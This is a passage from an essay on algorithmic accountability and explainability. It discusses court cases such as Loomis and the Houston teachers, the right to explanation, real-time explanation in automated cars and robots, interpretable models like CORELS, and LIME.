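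As Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, the proof does not show that the rule is good. The bank that refused people because of their neighbourhoods could commit to that rule in January, apply it to every applicant until December and prove that it had done so.

The proof also does not show that the inputs were true. If a clerk types in the wrong income, the bank commits to that figure and the proof still verifies. The State Department could also add invented applicants to the lottery and give their places to people it favoured. Kroll and colleagues say that preventing this requires further techniques borrowed from secure voting.

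An organisation can prove some things about the content of its rule, for example that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if her gender were reversed, but somebody first has to decide which properties matter. The neighbourhood rule would pass such a test for race, because changing an applicant's recorded race but not her address would not change the decision.

So the objection is stronger against demanding source code than against demanding transparency. The lottery would be transparent, in Hayes and colleagues' sense, to an applicant who only wants to know whether the department followed its own rule. Anything beyond that still requires a court that can open the envelope.

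### Disclosure without power

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) doubt that transparency would help much. They list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal, two of which directly concern accountability.

People can see a system without understanding it. When Google's photo app labelled pictures of Black people "gorillas", its engineers had complete access to the design and still could not say precisely where the fault lay. Ananny and Crawford think investigators should look across a system rather than inside it, because a platform's behaviour comes from code, data, staff, users and commercial pressures acting together.

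Disclosure may also fail to change anything. When it relies on shame, it works only on those who can be shamed, and an industry that few people have heard of, such as personal data brokers, can withstand exposure. If abuses continue after everyone knows about them, the public may become more cynical.

Bovens and Rost also accept that transparency isn't enough for accountability. That doesn't settle whether it is necessary. A regulator with the power to fine data brokers, for example, still has to find out what they did.

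The criticism changes what it makes sense to ask for, because someone has to be willing and able to use the information. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) make this point in the subtitle of *Transparent to whom?*, "No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience". Loi and Spielkamp distinguish direct accountability, in which a public body discloses information to everyone, from indirect accountability, in which it opens its systems to auditors who act for the public. They consider both legitimate. But when they examined 16 sets of guidelines on AI in government, they found that those calling for something like auditing were unclear about what the audit was for and what auditors were entitled to see, which could leave auditors dependent on the public body's permission.

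### Reliability in place of explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder, and researchers still don't fully understand why. As Vaassen (2022) notes in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, the philosopher Alex John London emphasises how often patients, doctors and researchers rely on treatments whose mechanisms they do not fully understand. Evidence from careful trials that these treatments work justifies using them, and London argued in 2019 that learned systems should be judged the same way.

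London adds that plausible explanations have done harm in medicine. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, on the theory that this would stop the disease returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. An explanation can persuade people without being true. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to explain may also miss diseases that the more accurate one would have caught.

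The usual counterexample is a neural network that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where they did well. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could safely go home, people might have died. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die given the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different question. London's remedy is to test a model for a specific use and allow no other. The reply is fair, but in this case people noticed the problem by reading a model.

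Reliability is a good defence of an opaque system where people agree on what counts as success and can measure it, such as whether a patient survived. In lending, hiring and sentencing, people often disagree about what the system should predict. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted cost reliably, but cost was a poor measure of patients' health needs.

The defence also depends on information, since a trial can persuade outsiders only if they can see who took part, what the researchers measured and how often the system failed. London's position therefore replaces transparency about the mechanism with transparency about performance. It also does not settle who is responsible in an individual case. Matthias remarks that it is no use telling someone that 97 per cent of lifts run within one per cent of their best performance if she wants to know who is responsible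 for hers.

A forum can sometimes judge an individual case without an explanation of how the system reached its decision. Vaassen suggests letting people have an outcome double-checked by a second decision-maker, human or machine, and says such checks could also provide grounds for holding the developer or deployer to account. If a program reports cancer on a slide and three pathologists see none, the hospital has to answer for the mistake, whatever caused it. This works only where the second opinion is better than the first, or at least independent of it. For a prediction that someone will reoffend, no such check exists at the time of the decision.

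Vaassen's own objection to opaque systems is about autonomy, and it would apply even to a perfectly reliable and fair system. A person who doesn't know what counts towards a decision cannot prepare for it. If an applicant is turned down for a job because of weak references, she can find better ones, but only if someone tells her that they were the reason.

### Whether people are any more transparent

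Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics of opaque AI have an inflated idea of human transparency. Nobody can inspect a judge's brain. They review evidence that much human decision-making is itself hard to see into, and worry that regulators will demand a kind of explanation from machines that no person could give. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in three lines:

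1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. So the concern is mistaken.

The argument is effective against demands to describe the low-level process behind a decision. When a hiring committee rejects a candidate, it says that her references were unconvincing, and nobody expects it to explain what happened in its members' brains. Vaassen accepts that it would be odd to want the equivalent from a machine. But the candidate does need to know which features of her application made the difference, and she can reasonably ask that of a committee or a program.

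Hill rejects the argument, and Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard, arguing that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation. The second premise is also open to doubt. If judges and machines are equally opaque, one could just as well conclude that both should be more transparent. Courts already push judges toward transparency by requiring written reasons that a higher court can review. Those reasons may not match what the judge actually thought, but they commit the judge to a position that others can attack.

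Loan officers and models also differ in practical ways. A lawyer can cross-examine a loan officer but not a model, and the officer can lose her job if she lied. A faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every branch of a bank on the same day, whereas prejudice varies from one loan officer to another. On the other hand, testers can run a model on a million cases, which they could not do with a loan officer. Treating people and machines fairly may therefore mean asking for different evidence from each, as long as the evidence lets a forum do the same job in both cases.

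### A right to explanation

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that the people subject to these decisions have a right to some of the information that has so far gone to whichever forum could use it.

Vredenburgh uses a theory of rights on which people have a right to something if it is necessary to protect an important and widely shared interest from a serious threat, and if the burden on others is reasonable. The interest here is what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which requires that people be able to adapt their behaviour to the rules and put their case to those who make decisions about them. This matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as a workplace or a benefits office. Opacity threatens this interest because a claimant who doesn't know the rule can neither follow it nor argue that the office misapplied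 it. Vredenburgh concludes that institutions owe people both causal explanations, which identify the rule that produced a decision, and normative explanations, which say what is supposed to justify that rule, and that the burden of providing them is tolerable.

A benefits office would largely account for its decisions if it could say "we stop payments when reported income exceeds this limit, because the scheme is for people below it." Nobody would need to publish a network's weights. However, a learned model may contain no such rule for the office to report.

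Critics have challenged the right to an explanation on several grounds. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, distinguish several meanings of the phrase and argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists. They reject, for example, a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, group this paper with a 2024 one by Taylor as institutional critiques. On this view, the right would demand far more openness than service industries, public policy or even the best scientific practice now provide, and imposing it on algorithms alone would distort the design of institutions. This applies Zerilli and colleagues' point about a double standard to how institutions are run.

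The second objection is that the explanations would not do what Vredenburgh wants from them. Taylor argues that the explanations people can generate for an algorithm may miss what made the difference to its decision. Grote and Paulo argued in 2025 that interpreting them correctly takes statistical training and knowledge of the field, which lay people cannot be expected to have. Huang and Grote are similarly pessimistic about the now-common statements that tell an applicant what change would have reversed the decision. If a bank has mixed up two people's records, telling the applicant "you would have got the loan with $5,000 more income" is an inefficient way to reveal the error.

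Huang and Grote propose a division of labour in which experts decide whether an institution should be using a model at all, by auditing it and monitoring its performance, and the public is entitled to an assurance that they have done so. The institution bears the burden of proof. Someone contesting a single decision is in a much worse position because she has to find the error herself. Huang and Grote would let her test a limited number of her own "what if" questions on the model.

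The critics make a good case against a general right to have every decision explained, but a weaker one against the interest behind that right. Experts can certify a model for a population without seeing an individual claimant's file, and the claimant is often the only person who knows that the file is wrong. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar gives a reason for explaining decisions that does not depend on whether the claimant can use the explanation. Those who govern must do so in a way that the public can know about and challenge, and opaque systems may make this impossible. This duty is owed to the public as a whole, so a journalist or an opposition politician could invoke it on the claimant's behalf.

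### Loomis and the Houston teachers

American courts have had to decide how much secrecy to allow when a score affects someone's liberty or job, and two cases a year apart came out differently.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two lesser charges arising from a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, which rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge referred to them when sending him to prison for six years. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He could not test whether the scores were accurate, because the company that made COMPAS treated how it weighs factors as a trade secret.

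In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Eric Loomis, who had challenged the use of a risk score in his sentencing because the method behind it was secret. The court reasoned that the score came from his own answers and his public criminal record, and that he had been able to check both. It also noted that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must state what other factors support the sentence. Every report containing a score must warn judges that the method is secret, that the score describes groups of offenders and not the individual, and that some studies have raised the question of whether such tools rate minority offenders too high.

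In the Houston case, the city's school district rated teachers partly by software from the company SAS, which compared their pupils' progress in standardised tests with progress across the state. A teacher could lose her job over a low score. SAS kept its equations and code secret from both the teachers and the district, so neither could recompute a score. The district also said it could not simply correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because rerunning the analysis would change everybody else's.

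The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal court allowed its claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. The court thought that a teacher who could not check her score might be unable to meaningfully challenge her dismissal. It threw out the claim that the scoring system was too irrational for the district to use at all, so the remaining objection was that nobody could check the scores, whatever their quality. The district settled later that year, before a final ruling, and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

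Both companies kept their formulas secret, and in both cases the person affected had some idea of what went into the score. But Loomis had a judge who gave reasons in open court, which a higher court could review, whereas a Houston teacher might have little to dispute except the score itself. The Wisconsin court's answer is still weak on the point Loomis raised. He could have found a clerical error by checking his answers, but not a badly chosen weight in the formula. Judges are warned to treat the score with caution, but the warnings don't give anyone a way to find out how much caution it needs.

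Kroll and colleagues' method would have helped the teachers only partly. With it, SAS could have proved that it applied one formula to everybody while keeping the formula secret. A teacher would still not have known whether the software had credited her with the right pupils, or whether the formula measured teaching. The Houston court did not insist on disclosure either, observing that a public body whose secret algorithm is incompatible with due process can drop the algorithm and leave the company its trade secret. That option came from the constitutional duties of public employers, which a private bank's customers could not have relied on.

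### The precondition that survives

These objections rule out the claim that accountability requires public access to a machine's workings. The weakest defensible version of the transparency requirement is that a forum with power over the people responsible must be able to find out who chose and ran the system, what it did in the case at hand, and whether that met the forum's standard. The forum can get this information directly or through experts it has reason to trust.

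The information can stay confidential and need not include the source code. It need not explain the learned model either, unless the standard concerns the reasons for the decision, as a ban on using race or sex does. In that case, the forum needs good evidence of what the output depended on, which may come from experiments that vary the inputs or from examining the model's internals. The Houston school district could not meet even this weak condition, because it could not check the scores it used to dismiss people.

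## How real-time decision functions work and what people grasp while they run

A court can spend months examining a single score, but a passenger whose automated car brakes for no obvious reason wants an explanation within seconds, while the software is already making dozens of further decisions. The explanation she can get depends on how the software makes those decisions.

### One cycle of an automated car

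Suppose that a car is travelling at 60 km/h, that its software makes ten decisions a second, and that a pedestrian is standing on the kerb 40 metres ahead. Every tenth of a second the software goes through the same steps:

1. It reads the sensors. Cameras supply images, and radar or laser scanners measure distances.
2. It estimates the state of the world by combining the new readings with its previous estimate. The result includes where the pedestrian is, how fast they are moving and where they might go next.
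3. It scores the possible actions, such as keeping speed, slowing gently and braking hard.
4. It sends the action with the best score to the brakes, accelerator and steering, and starts again.

In symbols, with o for the sensor readings, s for the estimated state, a for the action and t for the number of the cycle:

s_t = f(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

a_t = the action a with the lowest cost C(a, s_t)

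The function f updates the estimate, and C gives each action a cost. The cost can be a simple sum. Say the engineers set the cost of hitting someone at 1,000 and add a smaller cost for the passengers' discomfort: 0 for keeping speed, 2 for slowing gently and 10 for braking hard. The cost of an action is then 1,000 times the chance of a collision, plus the discomfort. With some invented chances, the sums come out like this:

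| Action | Chance of collision, pedestrian waiting | Cost | Chance of collision, pedestrian stepping out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 2% | 20 | 30% | 300 |
| Slow gently | 0.4% | 6 | 8% | 82 |
| Brake hard | 0.1% | 11 | 1% | 20 |

The car slows gently while the pedestrian waits and brakes hard in the first cycle after they step off the kerb. "A pedestrian stepped into the road" is a fair explanation of the hard braking, and probably the one a passenger wants. It leaves out the engineers' part in the decision. They set the penalty for the discomfort of hard braking at 10, a number a regulator would want to know about. If they had set it at 100, the total penalty for braking hard would have been 110, and the car would only have slowed gently.

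The estimate also carries over from one cycle to the next, so the same camera image can lead to different actions. A car may slow down when nobody is visible because its sensors picked up a child running behind a parked van two seconds earlier. Someone who looks only at the current image will miss the cause, which is one reason reconstructing a crash takes more than video.

### Plans with named steps and policies without them

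How easily someone can say why a machine acted depends largely on who or what wrote the rule for choosing actions. At one extreme is R5, a small tracked robot that searches a space for people. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, describe its reactive plan, a hand-written set of goals that the software checks again and again against what the sensors report. R5 has six goals, which they call drives:

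- Sleep shuts the robot down for a while to save its battery. Its priority starts very low and rises with time, and it can start only near an obstacle, so that nobody trips over a robot asleep in the middle of the floor.
- Protect Motors stops the robot and signals for help if the motors draw too much current.
- Moving So Look keeps the sensors scanning ahead whenever the robot moves.
- Detect Human starts when a heat sensor picks up what could be a person. The robot moves about and flashes coloured lights to get the person to move, which helps to confirm that someone is there.
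- Emergency Avoid makes the robot reverse and turn when an obstacle is very close.
- Roam sends it wandering around the space.

Each drive has a priority and a condition that releases it, and an urgent drive can interrupt a less urgent one before it finishes. If R5 roams up to a wall, its infrared sensors release Emergency Avoid, which outranks Roam, and the robot backs away. If a user asks why it reversed, the short and exact answer is that Emergency Avoid was active because the sensors had detected something close. The software can supply this answer itself because it reports the status of every element of the plan while the plan runs.

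A learned policy does the same job without such a list. A developer trains this decision function to choose actions, for example by trial and error or on recordings of human drivers. A tiny one might turn 100 sensor readings into 1,000 intermediate values, and those into scores for three actions. It would have 100 × 1,000 + 1,000 × 3 = 103,000 weights, and the software would use nearly all of them for every decision. The robot may back away from walls just as R5 does, but no single weight stands for avoiding obstacles, so a printout of all the weights would be useless to a passenger.

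*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) reviews robots that explain themselves. A robot with an explicit plan can use its goal to explain what it is going to do, its plan to explain how, and its current information about its surroundings to explain why. According to the paper, the reasons are not accessible when the behaviour comes from a black-box model. That claim is slightly too strong, given what auditors have recovered from networks' internals, but nobody can yet read off the reasons ten times a second and trust them as much as R5's designers trust the name of a drive.

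Explicit plans can limit a robot's flexibility. *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems*, a 2026 study, reports on a team at a Swedish car manufacturer that was considering behaviour trees, which set out a robot's steps in a branching diagram. A safety expert and a robotics expert both thought the diagrams gave an overview of a robot's mission. The robotics expert also saw them as hard-coded, and useful mainly where the mission did not need to be flexible. Neither had used behaviour trees yet, but the worry is understandable. Nobody can write down in advance everything that might happen on a city street, which is a large part of why developers train policies instead.

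Many machines combine learned networks with hand-written rules. In a car, a network may detect pedestrians while rules determine how the car responds to them. If the car brakes for a shadow, an engineer can say that it braked because the network detected a pedestrian, but may not know why the network made that mistake.

### Six seconds and a hundred metres

A car might tell its passenger, "I am slowing down because a pedestrian on the right may step into the road." Those 15 words take about six seconds to say at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute. If the car held its speed at 60 km/h, it would travel 100 metres in that time and make 60 more decisions. A car that was 40 metres from the pedestrian at the first word would, unless it braked hard, draw level with the pedestrian less than halfway through the sentence.

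Spoken explanations can't keep up with the decisions, so a designer has to choose which ones to explain. Most of the 60 just repeat the one before. Announcing only changes in the car's action, such as when the pedestrian steps out, would avoid that repetition. But it would also leave out decisions that changed nothing, and a passenger may most need to hear about one of those, such as carrying on at full speed because the software had failed to detect someone.

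The designer also has to choose the level of detail. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, point out that a robot may make decisions faster than people can tell one stimulus from the next, and that a reactive plan can call on its elements thousands of times a minute. They think this is too much to convey by sound alone, and want the level of detail to depend on the user, the type of robot and its purpose. A developer looking for a fault needs the sensor readings, but most end users would do better with an overview. For example, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SHRIMP*, use robot arms whose controllers run 1,000 times a second, but their system describes a whole plan to the user in a few steps such as "pick" and "pour".

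The hardest choice is when to explain. An explanation before the action gives people time to prepare, but the software must already have selected the action, and conditions must not change before it is carried out. At 60 km/h, seven seconds' notice means committing to a manoeuvre 117 metres ahead, which is possible for a lane closure but not when a child runs into the road. An explanation during the action can distract the user from the road. An explanation afterwards can be more detailed, but it comes too late to affect the outcome.

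Human drivers face the same limits. *NARRATE* (2026), a dataset intended to train cars to explain their decisions, covers 2,050 events. In each, experienced drivers or driving instructors in Brisbane, 35 in total, explained their decisions while driving, afterwards while watching a video, or both. They mention what stands out while they are busy driving, and can elaborate when they watch the video. A model trained on these explanations may learn to sound like a good driving instructor, but that wouldn't show that its explanations match its own decisions.

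### The Bath experiments

Wortham and colleagues tested whether untrained people understand the R5 robot better if they can watch its decisions as it makes them. They used ABOD3, a program that draws the robot's plan as a diagram and highlights each part as it becomes active. Developers use ABOD3 to find faults. For the public, the researchers hid the lower levels of the plan, showed mainly the robot's six drives, and did not explain the diagram.

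In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 moving around a pen containing objects and a researcher. The researchers had divided the participants into two groups of similar makeup, and only one group's video included the ABOD3 display. In the second experiment, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot for at least three minutes. A large monitor beside the pen showed the display only during some periods.

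Everyone then answered questions in their own words about what the robot was doing, why it stopped, why its lights flashed and what the person in the pen was doing. A researcher who did not know which group the answers came from scored each answer 0 if it was wrong or missing, 1 if partly right and 2 if right. The question about stopping turned out to be ambiguous, so the researchers left it out of the video scores, making the maximum 6. They reworded and counted it at the science centre, but the paper still gives the maximum as 6, so the scores from the two experiments may not be strictly comparable.

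| | Video, no display | Video with display | Live robot, no display | Live robot with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Accuracy of answers (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Intelligence rating (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

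The display nearly doubled the accuracy of people's answers in both settings, and differences this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0065 for the video and 0.0013 for the live robot). People who didn't see the display often didn't realise they were wrong. Among those who watched the plain video, 68 per cent said they understood what the robot was trying to do, but on average they scored less than a third of the available points.

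The display did not make R5 seem significantly more intelligent. Video viewers who saw the display were more likely to say that the robot was thinking, but this effect was borderline (p = 0.050) and was not significant with the live robot, so it may not be real. The result surprised the researchers, who had expected people to talk about the robot in less human terms once they could see how it worked. They suggest that people assume moving around a room is easy and were surprised at how many steps it took.

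A good deal of confusion remained. Even science and engineering graduates who had seen the display made up stories about the robot. One thought it was building a 3D map and might be about to throw something into a bucket, and another thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture. The diagram highlighted the Sleep drive whenever R5 stood still with its lights off, yet only one viewer of that video said the robot stopped to sleep. Some of the others thought the question was about shorter pauses.

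Part of the improvement may also have come from reading the labels. A viewer who sees "Detect Human" light up already has much of the answer to "What is the robot's task?" The viewer learns something true about the robot, but does not need to understand how its drives compete. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), an early report of the video experiment, suggests that other kinds of display might suit non-specialists better. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers later had a robot speak the behaviours it selected, and found an improvement comparable with that from the screen. Speech can evidently work when the robot is slow and the list of behaviours is short.

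Robot builders need this kind of help too. According to *Robot transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017), designers have difficulty working out what their own robots are doing just by watching them.

### Why the result may not carry over to learned policies

ABOD3 shows the plan that runs the robot. When Emergency Avoid lights up, that drive is moving the wheels. A learned policy has no such drives, so somebody would have to build a second program to examine the network and attach labels such as "avoiding an obstacle". If the labels were wrong, viewers would get a clear but mistaken idea of the robot. They might still score well on the Bath questions, because a plausible label can describe the robot's general purpose correctly but give the wrong reason for a particular turn.

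Those questions were mostly about R5's general purpose, which is rarely the hard thing to understand about a learned system. People know that an automated taxi is driving to the passenger's destination, but they can't tell why it stopped in the middle of the road. R5 was also slow and had only six drives, and the people watching it had nothing else to do.

People may want to know what a learned robot can do more than how it works. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) asked members of the public about robots run by foundation models, which are large learned models that can attempt many tasks. Some participants wanted to know about the robot's algorithm, but there was more agreement about wanting to know what the robot could do. One participant asked how it handled unexpected obstacles, which a developer can answer with test results even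 if nobody can explain the model.

### Cars that talk to the people inside

A driver who shares control with the car has far less attention to spare than a visitor to a science centre. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students drive a simulated car that braked by itself in emergencies, such as when someone walked into the road. About a second before it braked, one group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead") and a fourth heard nothing.

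The students who heard only what the car was doing drifted over the edge of the road most, 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both messages did so least, 1.06 times, but felt the most negative about the drive. The students preferred hearing only the reason. Koo and colleagues suspect that "Car is braking" encourages drivers to leave everything to the car, including the steering, which the car did not control. They think students disliked the combined message because it overloaded them. At 150 words a minute, its seven words take almost three seconds, so the car is already braking while the driver is still listening.

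This is weaker evidence for safety than it looks, because the researchers compared six measures of driving, including collisions, and only drifting over the edge of the road differed significantly. If the messages had no effect and the measures were independent, at least one of the six would still reach p < 0.01 about 6 per cent of the time. The mismatch between what drivers liked and how they drove still matters, because most later studies asked people only for their opinions.

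*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) varied when a simulated self-driving car explained its actions. Each of 32 people rode in the car four times. It explained its actions seven seconds beforehand, explained them within a second afterwards, gave no explanation, or gave one and then asked for permission to act. People trusted the car most when it explained itself beforehand. Averaged across the rides with early and late explanations, trust was no higher than with none, so the benefit seems to come from the warning more than the reason. Neither mental workload nor anxiety differed significantly. Asking permission did not help much either, and people rated the car that asked as less intelligent than the one that explained itself and went ahead.

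The four rides included different events, such as an oversized vehicle on one and a stopped truck on another, which may account for some of the difference. Nobody tested whether the passengers understood the car, and trust can be a poor measure of understanding. Du and colleagues cite an experiment by Körber and others in which people were asked to take over the wheel and were told why afterwards. The explanation made them feel that they understood the system better, but did not significantly raise their trust.

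Passengers soon tire of a car that always explains its actions. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) gave 41 people aged 19 to 30 virtual-reality rides as passengers, who either watched the road or used a phone. In one version, the car spoke at every event. In the other, the researchers decided beforehand whether it would speak at once, wait 20 seconds or say nothing. For example, it spoke at once about an approaching emergency vehicle but said nothing about a pedestrian when the passenger was watching the road.

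Passengers rated the selective car as less interruptive than the talkative one (2.14 against 3.71 on a seven-point scale), but also as less useful (3.71 against 4.51). The lower usefulness came from the car's silences, since waiting 20 seconds made no significant difference to usefulness. In the emergency-vehicle event, both versions gave the same message at the same moment, yet passengers still rated the interruption differently (1.90 for the talkative car, 2.46 for the selective one). Small differences in these ratings therefore mean little, but the overall interruption gap of 1.57 points is much larger.

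Average trust was almost identical, at 4.95 and 4.96, but the more people trusted automated cars before the experiment, the more they favoured the selective version. Some of the others took silence as a bad sign. One passenger said that it "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". People in that position only want to know that the car has noticed the pedestrian and don't need an explanation.

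### Showing what the car has detected

A display can give that information without a sentence. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested it in the worst case, a silent failure, in which the software misses a hazard and gives no warning. The 48 drivers in their simulator had to supervise a partly automated car and take over when necessary. Each met six silent failures, with one of four displays on the windscreen:

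- no added information;
- coloured boxes around everything the car had detected;
- a green line showing the path it planned to take;
- both the boxes and the line.

The boxes show the car's estimate of the state of the world, and the line shows the action it has chosen. When the software failed, a pedestrian might have no box, or the line might run straight through them, so an attentive driver could see the mistake before the car acted on it.

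Drivers who saw only the boxes reported more awareness of the situation than drivers with no display, by 0.61 points on a scale with a maximum of 7. Drivers who saw both the boxes and the line reported less awareness than those who saw only the boxes. The displays with the line raised trust the most, by about 16 points for the line alone and 21 for the line with the boxes, on a scale where drivers' scores ranged from 0 to 91. This is worrying because in all six situations the car was failing and about to hit something.

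Drivers took over in time in about 86 per cent of cases, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they did. Drivers who reported more awareness took over more often. A further analysis by Wang and colleagues found that all three displays indirectly helped drivers take over by raising their awareness somewhat, with the boxes alone raising it most. The ranking of the displays is very uncertain because only 12 drivers used each one and they reported their awareness in a questionnaire after the event.

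In all four driving experiments, the researchers knew exactly what each message or display should contain, which is a more important limitation than the experiments' size. They wrote the messages and scripted the events, and in Wang and colleagues' study they drove the "automated" car themselves while recording the runs. The experiments therefore show how people respond to correct or deliberately incorrect information, but not whether anyone could extract such information from a learned policy in the second or so available.

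### Robots that show their plan before they act

One way around the time limit is to have the machine plan first and wait before acting. With SHRIMP, someone with no training in robotics can type an instruction such as "clean the table", and a large language model turns it into a sequence of named steps for two robot arms. The user can watch the sequence in a simulation, change it and try again before the real arms move.

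Schroder and colleagues had 35 people use three versions of the system, with up to ten minutes of planning for each. One version hid the plan, so users could only reword their instruction. Another listed the main steps. The full version also let users open each step, play it separately and edit details such as where the gripper should go.

| | Plan hidden | Main steps visible | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
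| Simulations run per person | 4.65 | 4.31 | 7.61 |
| Plan revisions per person | 3.68 | 3.80 | 6.88 |

People rated the full version as more transparent than the one with the hidden plan (4.77 versus 4.34) and felt more in control of it. Seeing only the main steps did not significantly improve either rating. This result is less encouraging than the one from Bath, but the two studies measured different things. Wortham and colleagues marked people's answers against the robot's real plan, while Schroder and colleagues asked how transparent the system felt.

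The extra control took effort, with task load scores of 37.86 for the full version and 29.92 when only the main steps were visible. The increase was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest of the three tasks, where some people found the editing tools unnecessary. Task success did not differ significantly between the versions.

SHRIMP combines the two kinds of decision function. Its plans are lists of named steps, like R5's, but a learned model chooses the steps, and the list does not show why it chose them. Six participants noticed that similar instructions could produce different plans. Sometimes the model put the steps in an order that left an arm in an awkward position, unable to reach its target. Users saw the failure but did not know the cause, and one was still confused at the end about why the same prompts had worked the first time but not afterwards.

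## Methods that explain a model's decision and what each leaves out

Several methods try to show why a learned model, such as the one behind SHRIMP's plans, produced a particular output. Their differences are easiest to see on a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that a bank scores loan applicants with this formula, with income and debt in thousands of dollars:

score = 0.30 + 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debt + 0.04 × years at current address

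The bank approves anyone who scores above 0.50. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and one year at her address scores 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.40, so the bank refuses her.

### Models simple enough to read

This bank could just publish its formula, and the applicant could then check the arithmetic and work out what would change the result. The formula fully explains how the bank computed her score, but it doesn't justify the score by showing that people who move often repay less, or that the bank ought to hold moving against them.

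Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use readable models like this one wherever a decision can seriously harm someone. The usual alternative is to keep the black box and build a second, simpler model that imitates it. The imitation must be wrong in some cases, because a perfect one would make the black box unnecessary. If it agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing.

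Rudin rejects many engineers' claim that readable models are less accurate when the data comes in meaningful columns, such as income or number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped far more, because it let the team find and correct mistakes in the data.

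Rudin's best-known example is CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the short list of rules with the lowest value of

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. From records in Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced this model in under a minute:

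- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if they are 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if they have more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from the same county, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Longer questionnaires also create more chances for typing errors. If a clerk mistypes one entry in a hundred, a form with 130 entries has a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130).

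Anyone who reads the list can see that it ignores the seriousness of the current offence. COMPAS ignores it too, according to Rudin, but judges may not know that they have to consider it separately. Readers of the list can also see that the first rule treats young men differently from young women, and object to it.

The case for readable models is strong for loans and bail, where people have already organised the data into meaningful columns. It is weaker for a car's camera, whose inputs are pixels. Rudin thinks researchers can make vision models partly readable without losing accuracy, but such models would still be much harder to read than four lines of rules. Rudin also proposes requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are at the same task, which would at least test the matter case by case.

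### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

When a bank already uses a model that nobody can read, an analyst can still study how it behaves near one applicant. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, does this in four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the applicant, for example with a little more debt or a different income.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the scores.
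3. It gives more weight to copies that resemble her.
4. It fits a simple formula with only a few inputs to those scores, and presents that formula's weights as the explanation.

In symbols, f is the bank's model, g the simple formula, x the applicant and z an altered copy. LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The squared term measures how far g's output is from f's, and Ω penalises formulas that are too complicated to read. D is the distance between the copy and the applicant, and σ sets the size of the region around her that LIME covers.

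LIME would return the weights 0.01, −0.02 and 0.04 for the bank's formula, since the formula is already simple. Now suppose the bank adds a bonus of 0.15 for anyone whose debt is 10 or less. The applicant, whose debt is 12, still scores 0.40. If σ is so small that only debts between 11 and 13 count, LIME's explanation is that each extra thousand of debt lowers the score by 0.02. With a large enough σ, debts of 10 or less also count, so the bonus affects the explanation. Cutting her debt to 8 would raise her score by 0.23, or nearly 0.06 per thousand.

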